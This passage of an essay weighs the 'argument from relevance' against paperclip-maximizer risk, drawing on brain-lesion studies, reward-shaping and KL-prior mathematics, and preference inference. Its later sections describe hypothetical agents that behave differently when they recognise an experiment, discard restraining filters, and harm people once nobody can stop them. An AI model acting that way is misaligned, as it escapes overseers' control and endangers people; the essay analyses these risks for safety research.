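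Suppose a net holds 40 units and already contains 24 units of fish. The offer of fish then drops to 2 units a turn, while the offer of crab rises to 10. If the offers stay the same, filling the net with fish will take another eight turns, but starting again with crab will take only four, so the player should throw away the fish. In the experiment, the offers changed from turn to turn, so the researchers compared people's choices with those of a program that simulated many possible futures and picked whichever creature would fill the net soonest on average.

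All 30 healthy participants followed roughly the same strategy as the program, but they tended to stay with their current catch too long. They grew more reluctant to switch as the net filled up. They became less sensitive both to a collapse in their own supply and to better offers elsewhere, and their sensitivity to better offers fell faster.

A separate test suggested that attention was involved. The three creatures flashed on a screen for half a second, and participants then clicked where each one had been. They remembered the position of the creature they were collecting more accurately than the others, even though they knew the test had no effect on their catch. People with a larger memory advantage for that creature also persisted longer with their nets (correlation 0.50). Brain scans showed that activity in the vmPFC tracked progress towards a full net even between decisions, and people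 with stronger tracking were more reluctant to switch.

Holton and colleagues then gave the fishing task to patients with brain damage. Their abstract mentions 26 patients, but the analysis covers 23, because one failed the comprehension questions and two couldn't complete the task. The researchers searched the whole brain for places where damage was associated with less persistence and found only one, in the vmPFC, where five patients had damage. A second analysis started from the spot identified in scans of healthy people, where four of the same five patients had damage.

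These patients gave up on a bad net more readily than either healthy people or patients with other damage. Their choices were no more random than anyone else's. On average, the five filled a net in about 0.8 fewer turns than the other patients and about 0.3 fewer than healthy people, though the smaller gap could easily be due to chance. The "performance benefit" in the abstract is therefore an advantage over other people with brain damage.

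The experiment is stronger evidence about the vmPFC than about attention. The link between attention and persistence is a correlation among 30 people, and a third factor, such as how much someone cared about finishing a net, could have increased both. Still, attention is a plausible explanation, because people who barely notice the crab are unlikely to switch to it.

The filter made people more single-minded about filling the current net with fish, but worse at their overall goal of filling as many nets as possible. So a relevance judgment did interfere with maximization, as supporters of the argument from relevance would expect, but it did so by making people too focused on the current net, not because a competing value held them back. A paperclip maximizer with the same habit might keep working on a half-built factory long after it should have started a better one, and its only goal would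 still be to make paperclips.

The researchers point out that focusing on one goal is probably useful outside the laboratory, where constantly reconsidering everything would be slow and distracting. The fishing game showed all three options on the screen, so players lost little by attending to everything.

### A patient who bet better than anyone

Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage*, found another advantage in a gambling game. Players chose red or blue and then bet between £1 and £20 on winning. Each colour won either 70% or 30% of the time, and its chances could change about every dozen turns. A £20 bet on a 70% colour gains £8 on average. When both colours are at 30%, a player does best by betting £1, which loses 40p on average.

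A sensible player would therefore bet according to the chance that the chosen colour will win. Healthy people did this to some extent, but two irrelevant things also influenced them. They tended to repeat the size of their previous bet, and they bet less when the colour they had rejected also looked good. Both habits were weaker in sixteen patients with frontal damage on one side of the brain. Yet the patients won less, £8.24 on average compared with £13.97 for healthy people.

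A man known as MJ, who had vmPFC damage on both sides, won £114, more than any of the other 49 participants. He made his money by betting high when he was likely to win, and was not clearly better at choosing the winning colour. The size of his previous bet also influenced him less than it did healthy people. He performed normally on the Iowa Gambling Task, which counts against the view that people need an intact vmPFC to do well on it.

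Outside the laboratory, MJ resembles Elliot. He can take more than half an hour to choose from a restaurant menu, and finds decisions especially hard when there are many options. He also loses his temper easily. The habits that cost healthy players money may also help them choose quickly from a menu, although one case isn't enough evidence to establish this. MJ may also have widespread damage that doesn't appear on a scan, because his injury came from an assault that left him in a coma for two weeks.

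### Moral judgments and concern for others

Relevance judgments matter most for the paperclip story if they stop an agent from harming people. In 2007, Koenigs and colleagues asked patients with vmPFC damage about dilemmas in which someone could save several people by directly harming one. Schneider and Koenigs report that these patients were more willing to call the harm acceptable than healthy people or patients with other damage were. Philosophers call this answer utilitarian because it favours the best overall result. In a later study, patients who gave such answers showed weaker skin responses when giving them, which suggests that an emotional reaction normally holds people back.

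This is the best evidence from brain damage for the fourth premise. A healthy person can see that pushing someone off a bridge would save five lives, and still refuse because the act feels terrible. The feeling limits what people choose, since the researchers had already given them the option. The refusal may also reflect what people want, because most care about not killing anyone. But the patients judged only imaginary cases, and someone who calls an act acceptable might never do it.

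In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Patients with vmPFC damage refused unfair offers more often than healthy people, although this tendency weakened when the money was more immediate and noticeable. Someone who cared only about money would accept even a very small share, so the patients had not become coldly calculating in general. The damage seems to weaken some concerns and strengthen others, especially anger, rather than leave people with one goal.

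Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) came closer to isolating a single concern in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*. They measured how hard people would squeeze a handle to earn rewards for themselves or for a stranger. The 25 patients with vmPFC damage earned about as much for themselves as healthy people and patients with other brain damage did, but roughly a quarter less than either group for the stranger.

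These patients had become less concerned about another person, but they worked measurably no worse for themselves. If concern for others were inseparable from the ability to pursue a goal, we would expect both to suffer. However, the task offered only two options at a time, squeezing or resting, so it can't test whether people need a variety of concerns to cope with open-ended problems. The location of the damage also made a large difference. Patients with damage close to the midline helped the stranger less, while those with damage slightly further out helped more than other brain-damaged patients did.

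### From injured brains to other agents

That last result shows how hard it is to generalize about "vmPFC patients". The name covers several areas without agreed borders, and a group of patients may include people whose injuries have opposite effects. The causes of injury also vary. A slow-growing tumour gives the brain time to adapt, while a burst blood vessel or a blow to the head does not. Lockwood and colleagues note that most earlier studies had fewer than ten patients, which is very few given how much healthy people differ in generosity and willingness to work. The two studies by Holton and colleagues are also less independent than they look, because both recruited patients from the same hospital's records.

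Even so, the results fit a rough pattern. Patients had the most trouble with open-ended problems or a very large number of possibilities, as in Elliot's daily life, MJ's restaurants and Four-in-a-Row. They did well in the fishing and betting games, which had two or three visible options and a clear score. We would expect this if the vmPFC helps people narrow down what to consider, because narrowing is most useful when there is a lot to ignore. The food experiment fits less well, since those patients had only two keys to choose from and still chose badly.

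The pattern supports the first two premises for human beings, but it is much harder to infer from them that relevance judgments restrain single-mindedness. Healthy people's filters made them stick to a net they should have abandoned, and also made them reluctant to approve of killing one person to save five. Filtering can evidently strengthen or restrain a person's pursuit of one goal, depending on what the filter picks out.

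Evidence about what a human brain needs also doesn't establish what every capable agent needs. AlphaZero would probably play much worse if someone deleted its policy network, but that wouldn't show that the network had supplied a second goal. Similarly, Elliot's decline shows that he depended on something the surgery damaged, but we can't infer from it whether an agent built differently would need more than one goal to do the same job.

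## Telling a search heuristic from a hidden goal

We can't tell from brain damage whether the missing tissue had supplied a goal or only a way of finding good plans. In artificial agents, we can define the difference exactly. Some guidance speeds up an agent's search without changing its goal, while other guidance amounts to a hidden goal, a preference that sits in the option prior instead of the stated objective and changes what the agent finally chooses. The two are easy to separate in a formal definition but much harder to tell apart by watching an agent act.

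### Guidance that leaves the goal alone

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step, it takes an action in its current state, moves to a new state and sometimes receives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the program may take a very long time to find it, so designers often use reward shaping, which adds small rewards along the way.

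Shaping can go wrong. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a simpler version in which each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and can do this forever.

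Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to avoid the problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can represent how promising the state looks. For a move from state s to state s′, the program receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of a reward for each step before the program receives it. The bicycle example has no discounting, so γ is 1. If the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forward still earns 3 extra points, but a step back now loses 3. Going forward and back loses 2 points overall, as it did before the designer added any extra points.

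The same cancellation works over a whole sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This amount depends on where the program starts but not on what it does, so every policy's total changes equally and their ranking stays the same. The same policies are therefore optimal with or without the extra rewards. As Klassen points out, nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

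Without discounting, the potential must also be the same in every state where the task can end. Suppose a paperclip company credits its agent for each roll of wire in the warehouse and takes the credit back when the agent uses the roll. If the company cancels any remaining credit at the end of the year, the agent gains nothing by stockpiling. Otherwise, the agent has a reason to hoard wire.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged if the designer knows nothing else about the task. They didn't know that Porteus had published something similar to part of their result in 1975, according to *Reward Shaping*.

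Heylighen argues that an agent needs a way to judge its steps as well as the final result. A potential function scores every step, and the designer can base it on anything, including curiosity, neatness or a preference for wire. The theorem shows that the policies that are best for the original goal still remain the best. An agent can therefore need step-by-step judgments without acquiring a goal that competes with its own.

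Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that such guidance need not involve rewards. Many programs keep estimates of the future reward each action will bring. Wiewiora compared a program that receives the shaping rewards with one that doesn't, but whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s) in each state. Given the same experiences, both programs revise their estimates by the same amounts. They also choose each action with the same probability if they choose by comparing estimates, as almost all such programs do. We can therefore describe the same guidance as an extra reward or as an initial estimate, and the second description makes it sound much less like a value.

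A first guess can still do harm. Wiewiora notes that if the initial estimates are too low, the time a program needs to first reach its goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The theorem concerns which policies are optimal, but an agent with limited time may never find one. A bad potential can therefore keep an agent from finding a good plan for a very long time, even though the agent would prefer that plan if it learned its results.

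### A prior that works as a goal

Other guidance changes which choice is best, even for an agent with unlimited time. Suppose an agent chooses once from a list of options. Let r(a) be the reward for option a, π₀(a) the probability that the option prior gives it, and π(a) the probability that the agent chooses it. The agent sets its choice probabilities to maximize

Σ π(a)·r(a) − β·KL(π‖π₀)

The first part is the expected reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second part measures how far the agent's choice probabilities depart from the prior. It equals Σ π(a)·log[π(a)/π₀(a)], using natural logarithms, and is zero only when the two match. β sets how heavily the objective penalizes departures from the prior. Developers often train language models on an objective of this form.

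The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so we can split the divergence and regroup the terms:

Σ π(a)·[r(a) + β·log π₀(a)] + β·H(π)

H(π) is the entropy, −Σ π(a)·log π(a), which is higher when the agent spreads its choices more evenly. The agent therefore behaves exactly as if someone had added β·log π₀(a) to the reward for each option, along with a bonus for higher entropy. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so β·log π₀(a) is a penalty, and it is largest for the options the prior makes least likely.

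To find the best choice probabilities, we can put everything under one logarithm instead. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out the steps, which lead to

β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π\*), where π\*(a) = π₀(a)·exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities in π\* add up to 1, and the agent can't change it. A divergence is never negative, so the agent does best by making it zero, which it does by choosing options with the probabilities in π\*. To get these, it multiplies each option's prior probability by exp(r(a)/β) and rescales the results. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explains that the solution has this form whether the reward comes from human preferences or from checking answers.

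Suppose the paperclip agent has an ordinary option with a prior of 0.999 and a reward of 1, and a drastic option with a prior of 0.001 and a reward of 10. The table shows each option's reward after adding β·log π₀(a), and how often the agent chooses the drastic one.

| β | Ordinary option, adjusted reward | Drastic option, adjusted reward | Drastic option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 89% |
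| 2 | 1.0 | −3.8 | 8% |
| 5 | 1.0 | −24.5 | 0.6% |

At β = 5, the agent chooses a reward of 1 over a reward of 10 more than 99% of the time, even though it considers both options and knows what each would bring. Thinking for longer won't change its choice unless β falls. This lasting prior fits the definition of a hidden goal.

The prior gives only limited support to the fourth premise, that such values stop any one goal from overriding everything else. Unless the prior probability is exactly zero, a large enough reward can always outweigh the penalty. With β at 5, the agent would choose the drastic option half the time if its reward were about 35.5, and almost always if it were 100. A prior like this restrains an agent when the possible gains are modest, but not when they are enormous, as in the paperclip story.

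The penalty also depends on how unusual an option is, not how harmful it is. If the prior makes melting down the railway and giving the factory to an orphanage equally unlikely, the agent pays the same penalty for either. A prior learned from considerate people might make harmful plans rare, but the formula does not guarantee this. Because the penalty applies only to the agent's own actions, a prior of this kind limits the agent's choices but not its goals.

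Some researchers would call the prior a belief rather than a goal. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat π₀ as a belief, exp(r(a)/β) as evidence and π\* as the belief updated on that evidence. They accept that one can fold the penalty into the reward, but argue that this only redescribes the method and doesn't explain why anyone would choose such a reward. A language model trained for reward alone would, at its optimum, produce only its highest-scoring text, whereas some methods that minimize a divergence without maximizing any reward work about as well as the KL penalty. They conclude that the divergence explains the success of RL with KL penalties.

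Han, Li and colleagues (2023) go further in *Habits and Goals in Synergy* and give the prior no goal. In their simulated robot, the prior produces habits, which are what the robot does when nobody has given it a goal. To act on a goal, the robot updates the prior to take the goal into account. A KL term keeps habitual and goal-directed behaviour close together, so each can draw on skills learned for the other.

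Another oddity of treating β·log π₀(a) as a dislike is that its size depends on how finely we divide the options, which we wouldn't expect of an ordinary preference. Suppose the drastic plan comes in ten equally good versions, each with a prior of 0.0001. At β = 2, the penalty for each version is 18.4 instead of 13.8, so the agent seems to dislike the plan more. But it still chooses some version of the plan 8% of the time, because the bonus for variety offsets the larger penalty. This dependence is a good reason not to take the penalty literally as a desire, though how we interpret the penalty doesn't change what the agent does.

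### A short search that looks like a preference

Now suppose an agent cares only about reward but can't evaluate every option. It draws K candidates at random from the same prior, evaluates them and takes the best. It chooses the drastic option whenever that option is among the candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^K. This is 1% for K = 10, 63% for K = 1,000 and 99.3% for K = 5,000.

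This agent is a single-minded maximizer with a fading prior, but for any one value of K, its choices can match those of an agent with a lasting prior. With 6 candidates, it chooses the drastic option 0.6% of the time, as the other agent does at β = 5. With 86 candidates, it matches the other agent at β = 2, and with about 2,200, it matches the other agent at β = 1.

The resemblance extends beyond choices between two options. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under its mathematical assumptions, taking the best of many samples comes close to the best solution under a limit on KL divergence as the problem grows. In a small worked example, the two are close even with a modest number of samples. Someone who recorded an agent's choices in only one setting could easily mistake a short search for an extra preference, or the reverse.

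### What choices leave open

Economists face the same problem with shoppers. If a customer buys one laptop when a better one was on sale, they may have preferred the one they bought or may never have seen the other. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, studied what an observer can infer about someone who picks their favourite from the options they notice. Without assumptions about what the person notices, the observer can infer nothing about their preferences, because the person may have noticed only the option they picked.

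They therefore assumed that removing an option the person hasn't noticed doesn't change what else the person notices. This is plausible for someone who, for example, looks only at the first page of search results ranked by advertising or compares only the three cheapest suppliers. Under this assumption, if someone picks x from a list but switches when y is removed, the observer can conclude that they had noticed y. Since they picked x anyway, they prefer x to y.

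One of their examples fits the paperclip agent well. Suppose we offer the agent different combinations of the night shift, the wire contract and the railway plan, and it chooses as follows.

| Plans available | Choice |
|---|---|
| Night shift, contract, railway | Night shift |
| Night shift, contract | Night shift |
| Contract, railway | Contract |
| Night shift, railway | Railway |

These choices look inconsistent, but at least two explanations fit them. The agent may rank the railway first, the night shift second and the contract third, which is the order of their yields in paperclips, and overlook the railway whenever the contract is available. Or it may rank the night shift first and the railway last, and overlook the night shift when the railway is the only alternative. Under both explanations, the agent prefers the night shift to the contract, but we can't tell from these choices whether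 the railway is its favourite plan or its least favourite.

We can infer even less from perfectly consistent choices. Masatlioglu and colleagues note that an agent whose choices all fit a single ranking may have considered every option and followed that ranking, or may have noticed only the option it picked each time. An agent that never melts down the railway may therefore be completely indifferent to it.

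More assumptions or more data can settle the matter. If we know that an agent always considers at least two options, offering it options in pairs reveals its whole ranking. The agent in the table can't satisfy this assumption, because its choices between pairs form a cycle. Researchers can also gather direct evidence of what a person noticed, for instance by tracking eye movements or recording which web pages the person opened.

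Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more sweeping result. They describe an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, which is whatever turns that reward into behaviour, including all the agent's biases and blind spots. An observer who knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation still can't work out the reward function, because for any behaviour and any reward function some planner connects them. Three strange explanations always fit:

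- The agent has no preferences, and its planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- The agent is perfectly rational, and its only preference is to do exactly what it does.
- The agent wants the opposite of everything it does, and its planner is perfectly bad at getting what it wants.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and by that measure the strange explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. Any program that contains the true planner and reward can compute the behaviour, and a few more lines turn the behaviour into one of the strange pairs. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so a reasonable account of an agent is hardly any simpler than its exact opposite. Taking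 running time into account doesn't solve the problem either.

The proof assumes a computer language in which the extra steps are short, as they are in ordinary ones. The claim that a reasonable explanation of human behaviour would be more complex than the strange ones is a conjecture, supported by evidence such as the variety of human biases and disagreement over what counts as rational. The paper accepts that people can infer what others want. They do this all the time and often agree with each other, so they must share assumptions about what agents tend to want and how those agents tend to go wrong. Any claim to have found a hidden goal therefore depends on such an assumption, and whoever makes the claim ought to state it.

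If we assume that an agent is good at maximizing its reward, we can infer far more about that reward from its behaviour. Many reward functions can still explain the same behaviour, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes this problem in both economics and machine learning. But *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that, for a standard model of a nearly optimal agent, those reward functions differ only by a shaping term that doesn't change the goal. This doesn't help much with the argument from relevance, because part of the dispute is whether the agent is good at finding the best plan.

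An agent's beliefs also make its behaviour hard to interpret. It might leave the railway alone because it thinks the steel is useless for paperclips. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI system that has correctly learned the effects of two treatments. Doctors then want to use it for patients taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different models of how the body works fit everything the system has done so far, but they favour opposite treatments for the new patients. Even if an agent is competent and makes the best choices it can, its past behaviour often narrows down what it will do in a new setting without determining it.

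An agent may also still be learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies how an observer could infer the reward function of an agent that starts out choosing badly and improves. It gives methods with guarantees for some ways the agent might improve and proves that guarantees are impossible for others. An agent that ignores the railway in its first month at the factory may stop ignoring it in its second as it learns.

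### Four tests

Besides watching an artificial agent, experimenters can give it more time, suggest an option, change its goal or examine its workings. The table shows how likely two agents from the earlier examples would be to choose the drastic option under each of the first three interventions. One agent takes the best of 86 candidates, and the other has a lasting prior with β = 2.

| Situation | Best of 86 candidates | Lasting prior, β = 2 |
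|---|---|---|
| No change | 8% | 8% |
| Ten times as much search | 58% | 8% |
| Experimenter adds the drastic option to the candidates | 100% | 8% |
| Reward for the drastic option rises from 10 to 20 | 8% | 93% |

The agents are indistinguishable at first, but any one of the interventions separates them. Perhaps surprisingly, the last one, doubling the reward, makes no difference to the agent with the short search, because that agent already took the drastic option whenever it found it. The agent with the lasting prior responds strongly because it had been weighing the reward against a penalty.

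The easiest test is to give the agent more search time. If it then reaches the drastic option and takes it, the prior was only a shortcut, as when AlphaZero searches long enough to correct a poor prior. If it still doesn't take the option, it may have a hidden goal, but its search may also exclude the option altogether, or its model of the world may be too poor to show that the option is good.

The experimenter can reduce this ambiguity by describing the railway plan to the agent and explaining how many paperclips it would yield. An agent that had merely failed to think of the plan will adopt it. If the agent declines, the experimenter should check that it believes the explanation, for example by asking it to predict the yield. If it predicts 5 million paperclips but still settles for 20,000, something besides paperclips fairly clearly affects its choices.

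An agent that accepts the suggested plan is harder to interpret. Mentioning a plan may raise its prior probability, because people often go on to do what they have just been discussing, and a prior learned from them would reflect this. Suppose the suggestion raises the drastic option's prior from 0.001 to 0.5. Even with β at 5, the agent's probability of choosing that option would rise from 0.6% to 86%. The agent would seem to have overlooked the plan before the suggestion, when in fact it had a lasting prior that depends on what people have just said. The agent may also take the suggestion as permission.

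Changing the agent's goal shows whether the avoidance depends on that goal. The company could ask its agent to make staples instead, or to earn money. If the agent had learned to ignore railway plans because they never produced paperclips, it should start to consider them once they serve a new goal. The old habit may persist for a while, as it did in the experiments with months. If the agent knowingly rejects the railway plan under several different goals, the avoidance probably doesn't come from any of them.

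A well-chosen goal can also show what the agent is avoiding. Suppose the railway's owner has closed the line and asks the agent to recycle the track. An agent concerned about passengers or theft has no reason to refuse, so one that still refuses has probably learned a crude habit of avoiding railways rather than concern for the people who use them.

According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022), earlier studies found that combining an agent's behaviour across several tasks reduces the uncertainty about its reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that more tasks may not help when we don't know how rational the agent is. All three interventions in the table avoid this problem by assuming that the agent makes decisions the same way before and after the change. That assumption is reasonable for a simple program but less safe for an agent that can recognise an experiment and behave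 differently because of it.

Looking inside the system doesn't depend on that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the method with a poker player called Alice, who has a strong hand and must call or fold while her opponent, Bob, bets confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and think her cards will probably win, or she may want to charm him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is even better. Her call fits either of these opposite goals, but if Alice were a program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose.

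We would look for the stage at which the paperclip agent excludes the railway plan. If the plan never appears among the candidates, the limit is on which plans the agent finds. If it appears with a high score and a separate rule removes it, the limit is on which plans the agent chooses. If the agent predicts that the plan would produce a huge number of paperclips but still gives it a low score, the score depends on something besides paperclips.

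Reading code this way works only if the parts do what their names suggest. A variable called "chance of winning" might hold something else, and the learned numbers in a neural network have no names. The parts also may not be separate. A developer can train one network to choose with the probabilities π\*, and that network would reflect the combined effect of the prior and the reward without necessarily storing either one. An investigator might understand the network thoroughly and still find no boundary between its habits and its goal.

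### Discovery or description

If an agent turns down the drastic plan only because its search was short, it should accept the plan after a longer search and a clear explanation. An agent with a hidden goal would still turn it down. The claim that an agent has a hidden goal could therefore prove false, so finding that it is true is a discovery. It would also mean that an engineer who had blamed the short search and bought the agent more computing power had wasted the money.

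In other cases, the rival explanations predict the same behaviour under every test. Wiewiora's two programs behave identically, although one gets extra rewards and the other starts with different first guesses. Similarly, Korbak and colleagues would call a lasting prior with a known β a belief that the agent updates, and someone else could call it a second goal, but both would use the same formula and expect the same choices.

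An agent with a lasting prior doesn't reliably choose whatever best serves its stated goal, so it isn't a single-minded maximizer of that goal, whether we call the prior a search heuristic or a hidden goal. Supporters of the argument from relevance can count such agents as evidence for the third premise if the prior came from outside the stated goal.

The formulas don't determine which kind of prior a capable agent will have. Both example agents use the same prior to select candidates, and they differ only in that one also lets it count in the final choice. Having to narrow down the options doesn't force a designer to let the prior count in that choice.

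## Whether an agent would keep a filter that costs it its goal

Even if a designer lets an option prior count against some plans, the agent may change that. A capable agent can study how it plans, and some agents could rewrite their own instructions or train their successors. Suppose the paperclip agent's filter hides the railway plan, which would yield 5 million paperclips, and the best plan the agent has found would yield 20,000. The fourth premise of the argument from relevance, that such filters keep any one goal in check, holds for a capable agent only if the agent keeps the filter after discovering how much further it could advance its goal without it.

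### The filter as a tool

An agent that wants only paperclips has no attachment to its own habits of thought, so it would judge a change to its filter the way Häggström's maximizer judges a change of goal, by the number of paperclips that would result. It can have a reason to look for the railway plan without knowing about it. If a review of the filter would use computing time worth 20,000 paperclips and might turn up a plan worth 5 million, the review yields a net gain on average when the chance of success is above 0.4%. If the plan were worth 5 billion, any chance above one in 250,000 would be enough.

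The agent also has easy ways to find out that something is wrong. It could notice that a rival makes more paperclips on the same budget, or ask its employees for ideas. It could also spend 1% of its planning time on ideas that its filter rates as hopeless, much as AlphaZero adds random noise to its priors during training.

A defender of the fourth premise can answer that reviewing filters also takes a sense of relevance. The agent has thousands of learned habits and can't audit them all, so it audits the ones that seem most likely to be at fault. If it learned to judge this from the same human records as the filter, it might spend years improving how it buys wire and never ask why it ignores railways. This could delay the discovery for a very long time, but the agent has only failed to examine the filter, and a remark from an employee could be enough to make it do so.

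A maximizer might also decide to keep the filter after examining it. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described the "optimizer's curse", in which whoever picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to have overestimated its value. The problem grows with the number of options. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the agent's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 10 plans will seem about 1.5 better than it is, the best-looking of 1,000 about 3.2 better, and the best-looking of a million about 4.9 better.

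Strange plans are especially risky because the agent has less experience to draw on when estimating their value. Suppose the true values of plans vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar plans and 3 for strange ones. The standard correction is to multiply a plan's apparent advantage over the average by 0.8 if it is familiar and by 0.1 if it is strange. A familiar plan that looks 2 points better than average should then be treated as about 1.6 points better, and a strange plan that looks 10 points better as only about 1 point better.

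So even an agent with one goal has good reason to distrust ideas about railways that seem brilliant. But this distrust depends on the agent's ignorance. If the agent surveyed the track and got a quote from a foundry, its estimates would have less error, and it would discount them less.

### Many goals traded off as one

Supporters of the argument from relevance doubt that a capable agent would have only one goal. But having several goals doesn't by itself protect the filter. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of a single number, its utility. An agent that wants many things and trades them off consistently can judge its filter by expected utility, just as the paperclip maximizer judges its filter by paperclips.

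Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a common argument about AI danger wrongly assumes a system "monomaniacally focused" on one narrow goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in early 2026 that theorists described a superintelligence with one goal only because it made the mechanics easier to explain. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes his reply: "The number of things It wants bears zero relevance to anything." Yudkowsky argued that a system that gives 2 points for each paperclip, 3 for each staple, 1,000 for each giant mechanical clock, and points for a hundred other things would be just as dangerous as one with a single goal.

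Suppose a tonne of steel makes a million paperclips, 20 million staples or one clock. It is then worth 2 million points as paperclips, 60 million as staples and 1,000 as a clock, so the agent will turn all its steel into staples, just as it would if staples were its only goal. In Yudkowsky's version, the value of each product levels off, so the agent would eventually move on to paperclips and later to clocks, but it would still want the railway's steel at every stage.

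To protect the railway, an agent would need a goal that concerns the railway or the people who use it. Yudkowsky thinks a hundred goals that nobody controlled are hardly more likely than ten to include concern for people living good lives. He adds that humans would also look monomaniacal to a creature that cared only about arranging dust into heaps with a prime number of specks, because none of the many things humans care about involves those heaps.

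This reply is about danger, so it doesn't show that single-minded agents are likely. But it seriously weakens Heylighen's expectation that competing criteria will moderate extreme solutions, since the staples and the clocks don't moderate the demand for steel. The number of goals still matters a little. An agent whose only goal is to make exactly ten million paperclips could keep recounting them forever to be slightly more certain, while an agent with other goals would have a reason to stop.

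The reply is also less convincing for a system that learned from human writing, because its goals would not be an arbitrary list. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address this possibility in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an agent's preferences distort one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that cause agony, if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve people might likewise want to edit them first. They also warn that even if an AI's values produce humane behaviour in training, this is little evidence of how it would act with far more options. In a footnote, they write that they mostly wouldn't expect such values to survive once the AI began to reflect and modify itself, but the footnote doesn't explain why.

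Mowshowitz regards the psychological complexity of present AI systems as a way of coping with their limitations, and expects it to disappear as the limitations do. He says the same thing happens to people who become advanced enough in a narrow field. Chess supports only part of this, since strong players filter their options at least as much as weak ones do. Experts tend to lose the habits that don't help them win, but the fourth premise holds only if a capable agent keeps those habits.

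### Values that become simpler

A filter could also change without the agent deciding to remove it. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) describes how an agent can come to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare.

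Suppose the paperclip agent has learned to leave railways alone, pay its suppliers and tell inspectors the truth. It might come to see these habits as examples of not harming people, and then it would refuse to melt a working line but would recycle an abandoned one. Or it might see them as examples of staying out of trouble, and then it would melt the working line as soon as nobody could stop it. Its past behaviour fits both interpretations. Ngo similarly describes how curiosity, a liking for new tools and a habit of stockpiling could turn into a desire for power over the world, while human morality and a habit of cooperating with other AIs could turn into general benevolence.

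Two pressures affect how far this goes. One is toward simplicity, which training methods already favour and developers often encourage because it helps a system handle new tasks. Unsystematic values also leave an agent with no procedure for resolving conflicts between them, which Ngo compares to religious scholars endlessly debating how each old rule applies to modern life. The opposing pressure is conservatism, the tendency to keep existing values. Standard training changes a network gradually, and developers may deliberately make its core values hard to shift, since a system whose values change erratically is unreliable.

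People are often conservative about their values. They rarely feel a need for a theory of their tastes in food, and when two values conflict they can go with whichever feels stronger at the time. Ngo expects early human-level AI systems to be even more conservative, because neural networks have more capacity than brains do and less need to economize. He also doubts that systematization would lead to a goal like maximizing paperclips, because the system's earlier self would find such a goal alien. And for a system that already has the concepts, he thinks "maximizing human flourishing" may be almost as simple as a goal about tiny molecular shapes.

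Ngo's account includes an opposite process, value concretization, in which values become narrower. An AI that has learned to acquire resources, but then trains only where money is the sole resource, might end up wanting only money. Filters may weaken in a similar way, because a filter that works well keeps the agent away from the cases it covers, so training seldom exercises it. Ngo calls the whole account vague and high-level, and it is best read as a list of pressures whose relative strength nobody had measured. Its nearest support from AI was grokking, in which a network that has long since fitted its training examples suddenly learns the general rule behind them.

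### Values that steer the search

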